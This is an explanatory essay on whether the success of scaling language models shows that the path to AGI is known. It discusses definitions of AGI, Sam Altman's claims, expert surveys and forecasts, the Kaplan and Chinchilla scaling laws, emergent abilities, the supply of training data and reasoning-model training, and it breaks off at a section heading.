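# Does the success of scaling language models show that the path to AGI is known?

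## What does it mean to say that the path to AGI is known?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Most companies that say they are trying to build one work with large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs have improved steadily as developers trained them with more computing power and data, and some people in the industry infer that they now know the path to AGI and only have to follow it. Others reply that the same gains would have appeared even if the current method needed a few changes to reach AGI, or an idea that nobody has had yet. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words, because people use both "AGI" and "knowing the path" in several senses.

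An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with what actually comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Scaling means training models with more parameters, data and computing power, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to those three quantities.

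Pretraining alone produces a model that predicts text well but is a rather unreliable assistant. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as programming many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. They also use more computing power when the finished model answers (inference compute), so that it can write out a long chain of reasoning before replying. Finally, they add a harness, which is software around the model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the harness make up the current recipe. People now also use "scaling" to mean larger runs of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so an argument that "scaling works" may rest on any of several trends.

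### Two definitions that disagree

OpenAI has historically defined AGI, in Time magazine's wording, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition means comparing the system's work with people's, occupation by occupation, to see whether the system does better at most of what the economy pays for. The definition concerns only the system's output, not how it acquired its skill.

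In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, defines AGI by how a system gets its results. An AGI has very large effects on the world by the same sort of route as humanity: it figures out how to figure things out, figures out a great deal that way, and uses the results to make powerful artefacts. A program that only searched through arrangements of atoms, and so discovered how to manufacture things with atomic precision, might be just as dangerous, but it would not be AGI in this sense.

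A system might learn from examples of nearly every existing kind of paid work and do most of it better than the people who now do it, but make no progress in a field that has no examples. That system would be AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under TsviBT's. The reverse would be true of a system that could found new sciences but did most clerical and manual jobs badly. The current recipe might therefore lead to AGI under one definition and stop well short of it under the other, so the claim that the path is known is definite only if the person making it says which definition they mean.

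Time also describes a financial definition, reportedly part of an unpublished agreement between OpenAI and its backer Microsoft. Under this definition, AGI would arrive once a system could generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, then 100 billion dollars. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists an "illusion of consensus" among the traps that talk of AGI creates for researchers, since people use the same word while pursuing different things.

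### Four claims in one sentence

Even with the definition of AGI settled, "we know the path to AGI" can express four claims. The sufficiency claim is that the current recipe, carried out at a scale people can attain, would produce AGI. This could be true without anybody knowing it. The grounds claim is that somebody has good reason to believe the recipe is sufficient. The understanding claim is that somebody can explain why the recipe works, well enough to tell which ingredients matter and what would happen without them. The distance claim is that somebody knows how much more computing power, data or time is needed.

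An example from baking shows that these can occur separately. Suppose a woman who has never heard of leavened bread mixes flour and water in a bowl, leaves it in a warm kitchen, and every day throws out half and stirs in fresh flour and water. Within a week or two, the wild yeast in the mixture will usually be vigorous enough to raise a loaf. Her procedure was sufficient from the start, but she has no reason to think so because she has never seen a risen loaf. She also does not know that yeast exists or whether to wait a week or a year.

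A village baker in 1700 didn't understand how yeast works, but after thousands of loaves he had excellent grounds for trusting his leaven and knew within an hour or so when the dough would be ready. A good record can stand in for an explanation, so the fact that nobody can fully explain how neural networks do what they do is not a decisive objection to a claim about AGI. But nobody can point to a series of undisputed AGIs produced by the current recipe. Anyone who claims to have grounds for thinking the recipe is sufficient has to find them elsewhere, either in a theory of what general intelligence requires or in the trend of models that fall short of it.

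TsviBT similarly distinguishes between having enough ideas to make AGI and having ideas that are knowably sufficient. TsviBT thinks, though not very firmly, that humanity does not already have enough ideas. Ideas knowably sufficient to make an AGI in practice also seem neither widespread nor obvious to TsviBT, based on limited experience of the field.

People often rely on what the essay calls the "no blockers" intuition, that researchers have removed certain obstacles between existing systems and AGI, so AGI could now come at any time. TsviBT answers that bridges don't hold weight just because nothing is blocking them; somebody has to do the engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress whose objection the essay records, points out that growing things do tend to succeed unless something stops them, and that animal breeders got results while understanding hardly anything about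 how their animals worked inside. TsviBT grants this but thinks it transfers badly to AI, because breeders select from creatures that were already highly optimised and AI developers have no such stock. A reader who thinks the written record of human thought is itself a stock of competence, and that pretraining draws on it, will find the breeder a closer parallel than TsviBT does.

### What Sam Altman has claimed

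The best-known assertion that the path is known comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a January 2025 blog post, "Reflections", Altman (2025) wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He was claiming to have grounds for believing that some procedure is sufficient. He made no claim about understanding, and none directly about distance, though the next sentence of the post suggests that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that same year. Altman also wrote that there was still a great deal OpenAI did not know, and that he expected more of the twists and turns that AI development had already taken. These remarks are consistent with his claim, and the baker could have made them too.

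It is harder to tell which procedure he had in mind. The post describes models capable of complex reasoning as "the next paradigm", which the company had just entered. He also expected further twists, so he was not clearly claiming that OpenAI could reach AGI just by scaling up the methods it had that January. He may have meant that he trusted the company's researchers to find whatever changes were needed. The evidence for that kind of confidence would be OpenAI's record of finding improvements, more than the smoothness of any one scaling curve.

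His later posts of 2025 partly fill this in. In "Three Observations", from February, he conceded that AGI was a weakly defined term and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Covering "many fields" is arguably a lower bar than doing most economically valuable work. He thought the technical path ahead looked fairly clear, and he gave something like a reason. A model's intelligence, he wrote, roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and the scaling laws that predict this hold over many orders of magnitude. (This means that each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor.) Strictly speaking, though, scaling laws relate resources to loss, and the post does not give the separate argument needed to get from lower loss to more intelligence.

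By June, in "The Gentle Singularity", Altman was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He judged that the least likely part of the work was over, because the hard-won scientific insights behind OpenAI's models would go very far. He also wrote that most of the path ahead was now lit, and that the dark areas were shrinking fast. Even if most of the path is known, the remaining part could contain a problem that blocks progress. He also expected 2026 to bring systems that could arrive at novel insights, an ability much closer to TsviBT's idea of AGI than to the economic one.

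### How opinion divides

Even people inside the industry challenged Altman's confidence. Time quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as saying that it was too uncertain whether AGI could be achieved on existing hardware to make categorical declarations. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told AFP in early 2025 that scaling up LLMs would not by itself lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reports. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has since argued that the field needs new research as well as more scale.

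The figure that sceptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. Its president convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and drew on a survey with 475 respondents, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Of the respondents who answered the relevant question, 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

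Press accounts tended to narrow the survey's question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a question about scaling up large language models, and the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* suggests the same. The survey asked about current AI approaches in general. The doubt that respondents expressed is therefore broader than the headlines suggest, but also vaguer, because respondents had to decide for themselves how much a method could change and still count as current. A researcher who thought one modest addition would be enough could answer "unlikely", and so could one who thought the whole field was pursuing the wrong approach.

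In AAAI (2025), 67 per cent of respondents were mainly affiliated with academia and 19 per cent with corporate research; about a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer on. Some 55 per cent took the questions about reasoning and 31 per cent those about embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), and the chapter on embodied AI includes a warning about this self-selection. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76 per cent is a share of those who chose to answer them, who may have been far fewer than all 475 respondents.

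Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 per cent said that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques used to be symbolic (explicit rules and logic, as opposed to patterns that a network learns). They may be right, and they know the history of the subject, but their doubt that scaling neural networks is enough follows largely from this view of reasoning and adds little to it. The report also dates from March 2025, so its respondents had not seen later models.

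More recently, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit and score predictions, asked its standing panel of experts if and when AGI would arrive, leaving open how it would be built. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition. A commercially available system must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median forecast date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually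 good records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also put the probability at about 80 per cent.

Multiplying the conditional figures by 0.8 gives a chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. (These figures are approximate because the medians of the two answers may come from different people.) They are compatible with different opinions about the path. An expert may give 2050 because she thinks the current recipe is sufficient but slow and expensive to carry out, or because she expects it to fail and a better one to be found around 2045.

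Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models under human direction and checking, compares two answers from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, it was 2116, 69 years later. Different wordings of the same definition can shift answers by a further ten to fifteen years. The estimates also change quickly. A year earlier, the median for outperforming humans at every task had been 2060. Respondents may have had good reason to change their minds, since ChatGPT was launched in the interval, but estimates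 that move so far in a year cannot have rested on firm knowledge of how far away such machines were.

### What such counts are worth

Forecasters, like survey respondents, are partly self-selected. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers charity's review of expert forecasts, suggests that Metaculus, a website where volunteers post predictions, may attract people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters of political events used the same definition of AGI and gave a median 25 per cent chance of it arriving by 2048, a much later forecast than those on Metaculus. They too answered before ChatGPT. The wording of a question can also influence the answers. A comment beneath titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the Forecasting Research Institute for giving its panellists a baseline scenario that seemed more optimistic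 about AI than several independent forecasts, which made it hard to tell what the panellists would have predicted unprompted.

Money is a more obvious reason for caution. Fortune observes that predictions of early AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on computing hardware and the energy to run it. OpenAI also had a contractual stake in the term. Time reports that, under the agreement then in force, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's own board could declare at its reasonable discretion. Altman was aware of how this might look, and added a footnote to "Three Observations" saying that he did not intend to alter or interpret the definitions that governed the relationship with Microsoft.

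Academics also have a stake in the answer. As AAAI notes, the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop, and if progress depends only on scale, university laboratories have less to contribute. These interests don't make anyone's opinion false, but an executive raising capital would probably express confidence whether or not the path was known, and a professor with a rival research programme would probably express doubt either way. A listener therefore learns more from their reasons than from their confidence or doubt.

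Copying is harder to detect. A poll records ten votes whether ten researchers examined the evidence separately or one examined it and nine adopted her conclusion because they respect her, but the agreement is much stronger evidence in the first case. Economists call the self-reinforcing version of this an information cascade, in which each newcomer gives more weight to what others believe than to his own impressions, and so adds to the apparent consensus that the next newcomer sees. TsviBT worries that much of the belief that AGI will arrive early has spread this way, and that merely publishing probabilities contributes to it.

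In the same essay, TsviBT remarks on how many different reasons people give for expecting AGI soon. The conclusion may be so well supported that many separate arguments lead to it, or the arguments may all rest on one unstated premise. The variety may also reflect whom TsviBT talked to, a group TsviBT admits was unrepresentative. Or people may hold the belief for some other reason and find the arguments afterwards. Doubters can copy one another just as easily, especially when a figure like 76 per cent is repeated without the question respondents were asked.

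Copying cannot explain everything, however. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Persistent disagreement among well-informed people says little about whether the current recipe is sufficient, but it counts more heavily against the claim to have grounds for thinking so. If published evidence established that the recipe would work, people who had studied it closely would probably have converged by now. A company might still have decisive unpublished results, but outsiders would then have to rely on the word of a company that raises money on the strength of such claims.

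## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

Scaling laws let researchers predict a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, before they train it. People who believe that the path to AGI is known often cite these laws, reasoning that a company that can predict how good its next model will be already knows how to make progress and only has to pay for it. That reasoning needs a further argument connecting lower loss to anything a person would call intelligence.

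The best-known early laws come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), by a team at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. The team trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a model predicts at each step.) The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the number of parameters by a fixed factor cut the loss by a fixed fraction. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5 per cent, provided there was enough data and computing power. The pattern held across six orders of magnitude in parameters, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

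Kaplan and colleagues also concluded from their curves that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times more text. Developers accordingly built very large models and trained them on comparatively little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

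Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that this advice was wrong. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

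Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. They had also relied mostly on much smaller models than Hoffmann's team did. Both teams saw smooth curves, so researchers could not tell from smoothness alone that the largest models of the day were using their compute inefficiently.

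### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

In the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with complete knowledge of how people write, because their next words are partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for having seen a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as the model and its training data grow. Compute has no separate term because N and D determine it. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

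The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data takes about a hundred times the compute. It reduces the penalties to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81.

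A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 14 per cent on average (strictly, a geometric average). A loss of 1.81 corresponds to about 16 per cent, and the perfect predictor would reach only 18 per cent. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore removes about half of the loss that scaling can remove. Another hundredfold increase would remove half of what was left, lowering the loss by 0.06 rather than 0.12.

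Sam Altman's logarithmic rule about intelligence follows from this formula only if each halving of the remaining loss adds as much intelligence as the one before. This may be true, but the formula gives no evidence for it.

The constants are also less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots on a published chart, fitted the formula again and got substantially different constants. The original paper had rounded some values too heavily, and the DeepMind team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit.

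| Predicted loss | Constants of 2022 | Constants of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two versions give similar predictions for Chinchilla, even though it had about four times as many parameters as the largest model that supplied data. Their predictions differ more for the hundredfold run, which lies much further beyond the data. For that run, the 2022 constants give a loss slightly lower than the 2024 estimate of what a perfect predictor could achieve. That estimate has a standard error of 0.03, so the comparison isn't exact, but the same experiments evidently leave considerable doubt about how much further the loss can fall.

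Others have since tested how well the formula extrapolates. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits it to the smaller runs in DeepMind's data and compares its predictions with the larger runs. The wider the gap in compute, the worse the predictions become. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, worked with models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied how hard they searched for good hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. With 4 settings per model size they saw no law at all, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. At 64 it became visible, and only at 256 was it accurate. The law describes what well-tuned models achieve, so a developer who follows it also needs the engineering skill to keep each larger model well tuned. (This does get easier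 with size, they found.)

There is no generally accepted explanation for why the loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists the question as open. The lack of a theory matters less at scales where the law has been tested than when a developer extrapolates a hundredfold beyond them. A theory could indicate where the law stops holding, but at present developers find out by training the model.

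### From loss to abilities

Even if the formula and its constants were exactly right, the formula wouldn't relate a model's loss to its abilities. We can't use it to work out whether a model with a loss of 1.81 could plan a construction project, whether making a scientific discovery requires a loss of 1.75, or whether even a perfect predictor of existing text could do either.

A model can get much better at following difficult arguments with little change in its loss, because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens depend on grammar, the topic or a stock phrase. If one token in a thousand can be predicted only by following a difficult argument, and a new model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, its average loss falls by less than 0.005, which would be hard to see on a chart. Slightly better guesses about punctuation and style could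 reduce the loss much more.

Kaplan and colleagues themselves thought it important to find out whether lowering the loss would keep improving results on language tasks, and they warned that smooth improvement could hide qualitative changes. They compared this to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which inventions produced it.

Loss is still a useful guide to ability once a model with that loss has been trained and tested. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. A developer can therefore train one model to a loss of 1.81, test it, and learn what other models trained on the same data to that loss can probably do. Before anyone has trained such a model, though, a developer can't tell from a predicted loss of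 1.81 how it will perform on the tests.

The best evidence that developers can sometimes do better comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company very accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that had used up to 10,000 times less compute. It used no partial results from GPT-4's run, and it measured the loss on internal code that was not part of the training data.

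OpenAI also predicted something closer to an ability, namely how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. It registered these predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group, which the report charts, was again very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

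This is a real success. OpenAI committed to its predictions in advance, which is a harder test than fitting a curve to known results, although the company judged the predictions itself. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI could extrapolate a success rate only for problems that smaller models sometimes solved, because a rate too close to zero is almost impossible to measure. If no existing model has ever carried out a year-long research project, there is no success rate to extrapolate.

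OpenAI found that the trend from earlier models mispredicted GPT-4's performance even on a short task, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Among smaller models, the larger ones had done worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls abilities emergent if smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. According to the paper, nobody could have predicted these abilities directly by extrapolating from the smaller models. If many important abilities are emergent, researchers could watch loss follow a smooth curve for years without learning what the next model would be able to do.

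Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that these jumps might be a mirage, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. They argued that a steady improvement can look sudden if researchers score it harshly. For example, a model might get credit for a sum with a ten-digit answer only if all ten digits are right. If it gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time, it will solve about 0.1 per cent of these sums. At 80 per cent per digit it will solve 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will solve 60 per cent. A steady rise in accuracy per digit therefore appears on a chart of completed sums as almost no progress followed by a sudden jump.

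*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) gives an example from real models. Of the 19 models compared, those trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. When the researchers measured accuracy at each step, a trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step but failed at the last, which was a simple division. They suspect that small errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

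However, giving models partial credit doesn't always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Scores still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Whether a jump appears also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that some small models acquired a skill gradually as they grew and others abruptly, although they differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The probability of learning the skill may have been rising smoothly all along, but if a company can afford only one large run, chance still affects whether that model learns it.

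*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that scores on multiple-choice tests, the most common kind of benchmark, are also hard to predict because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options as well as how much it gives the right one. A model can give the right answer more probability than before and still get the question wrong because the probability of a wrong option has risen even more.

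The dispute over whether emergent abilities are a mirage matters less for AGI than it may seem. Gentle scoring helps researchers see progress, but harsh scoring often suits the work AGI is supposed to do, since an employer wants the finished project and a proof with one false step isn't a proof. Harsh scoring also produces jumps, so optimists can't use a smooth curve to predict when such abilities will arrive. Sceptics have a problem too, because a model that scores zero on a long task may be closer to succeeding than its score suggests.

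### How often do test scores follow a curve?

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average performance over many tasks from its loss. They left predicting performance on individual tasks to future work.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the 46 tasks in the same data one at a time. Only 18, or 39 per cent, improved along a smooth and predictable curve. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise. The averages had been predictable partly because irregularities in individual tasks can cancel out.

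Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks and found different patterns on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve for one group but went up and down for the other, which had formatted the questions differently. Some irregularity may come from the experiments rather than the tasks. On a reading test called BoolQ, for instance, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues therefore call scaling laws for tasks unreliable under current practice, but allow that better methods could change this.

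*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports some progress in predicting test accuracy at 1.4 million training steps from measurements during the first 80,000. On a typical measure of error, predictions from the loss were off by 5.9 percentage points and predictions from compute by 5.5. Metrics that the researchers tailored to each task using example solutions reduced the error to 2.4 points. On HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the sensible ending to a passage, all the curves fitted the early measurements well, but the one based on the loss then overshot by about nine points. Even on a simple test, a close fit to past results did not guarantee a good prediction. The tailored metrics also depend on example solutions, which are scarce for work that nobody has done yet.

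*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, instead estimates how high a score developers can get from a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses results on six benchmarks from about 7,000 versions of models, which had also been through later stages of training, such as instruction tuning. For each benchmark, the researchers drew a curve so that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of compute scored below it. They then checked whether the curve from one period still held for the models of the next.

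The curve held on four of the benchmarks, where the share of newer models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the old curve, so the same pretraining compute produced higher scores than before. Zhang and colleagues compared older and newer models only where they had used similar amounts of compute. Their result therefore supports the idea that the relation between compute and scores can be stable over time, but it doesn't test whether the curve would hold for models much larger than any in the sample. They also point out that a new kind of training or a new design could raise the scores that a given amount of compute can achieve.

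Together, these studies show that researchers can often predict test scores fairly far ahead if they use the right measure. But they have to establish the pattern separately for each test, and nearly all the tests consist of short questions with known answers. Being able to predict scores on such tests doesn't mean researchers can predict whether a model will be able to run a laboratory.

### The supply of text

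The formula also assumes that a developer can always get more text. Hoffmann and colleagues state that the runs behind their analysis used less than one full pass through the data, so the formula describes training on new text. It has no term for the effect of repeating text or for the quality of the text.

If training data ran out, more parameters would be a poor substitute. With the 2022 constants, a model limited to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could never get below a loss of 1.85, however many parameters it had, because the data penalty would stay at 0.163. Larger models also need much more data to keep the best balance between the two. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion on about 216 trillion.

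Developers have used text faster than this. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times what the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model of that size. The reason is largely commercial. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run once customers use it. Llama 3's training already used slightly more text than the hypothetical hundredfold run in the worked example. Increasing that run's compute another hundredfold, in the same proportions, would take 140 trillion tokens.

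Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in "AI scaling myths" (2024) that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, whereas users care about new abilities, and no law governs when those appear. They also thought that companies were already using all the readily available data. Even a transcript of everything on YouTube would add much less than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Companies could always find more text, but it would cost more and more to get, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that text written by models could fill the gap. They wrote that scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude or might already be over, and they saw virtually no chance that it would lead to AGI by itself.

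Their point about the loss was right, and a count published a year later supported it by finding only 18 of 46 tasks predictable. But they went too far in denying that abilities follow any regular pattern, since average scores and some individual benchmarks do. The lack of a law also doesn't justify "virtually no chance", because if we can't predict which abilities will appear with more scale, we can't rule out the ones needed for AGI. To support the stronger claim, they suggested that models may learn only the kinds of task found in their training text, in which case more text would eventually stop helping. They favoured this view but called the evidence for it incomplete.

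Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about data has described pretraining better than it has predicted progress. Models have continued to improve since 2024, and the mathematics scores that Zhang and colleagues collected rose even when pretraining compute stayed the same, so bigger pretraining runs cannot explain that rise. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that DeepMind's Go programs had become superhuman by generating their own practice games, and thought programming might benefit from a similar approach, but they expected such fields to be exceptions. Developers have since made reinforcement learning on problems with computer-checkable answers a standard part of training. This method depends more on having such problems than on new text, and neither the 2020 formula nor the 2022 one includes a term for it.

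## How much of recent progress came from making models bigger?

Between 2020 and 2026, developers trained larger models and also changed how they trained and used them. The 2020 method was to pretrain a network on text and keep enlarging it, and it has a strong record if nearly all the improvement came from size. If much of the improvement came from methods developers added later, the progress is weaker evidence that the 2020 method was already sufficient for AGI, because nobody knows how far it would have got by itself. The results count in favor of the current recipe either way, but that recipe has existed in its present form for only about two years.

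### What developers added

In 2020, GPT-3 was little more than a pretrained network. A user who typed a question might get an answer or a list of similar questions, since both are plausible continuations of the text.

In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences. In this method, people compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to give answers that the second network scores highly. The resulting model usually does what the user asks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) lists training on instructions among the methods that make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. A scaling law for pretraining loss therefore does not account for this improvement.

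The next large change came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train such a model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or programming. The model writes out a long chain of working, but the program marks only the final answer. Because the mark depends on whether the answer is correct and not on anyone's taste, the model can learn approaches that its developers would not have thought of.

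This training also made inference compute more valuable. A reasoning model can make good use of much longer reasoning, so a developer can raise its scores by letting it write more before it answers. The developer pays for training once but pays for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model.

Developers also built harnesses that turn a model into an agent. A harness sends the model's output to a tool, such as a code interpreter, then gives the model the result and lets it choose the next step. It is hard to say how much progress came from harnesses, but the same model can score very differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles depending on the harness. Developers still start with a pretrained network and make all these additions to it.

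### A better model from a smaller training run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known case of progress without a bigger training run. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. To keep this up, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, according to an article in an online publication, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February of the same year. This estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. OpenAI did not publish the figures.)

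Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on everything that followed it. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could do as well by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

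According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and the materials. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more experiments, more compute for each experiment and a large supply of good problems, and competitors were already ahead in programming. Epoch AI's comparison of the two models counts only the final training run. It puts OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development at about 5 billion dollars in 2024 and a projected 9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, even though its final run took less.

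Larger pretraining runs were still improving models when GPT-4.5 came out, although it disappointed many people. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to derive a relation between pretraining compute and benchmark scores. Meta released all eight within eight months in 2024, so differences in method should matter little. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as the relation predicts, so a tenfold increase still produced about the same gain as before. By then, however, developers had found a much cheaper way to get a similar gain.

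### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

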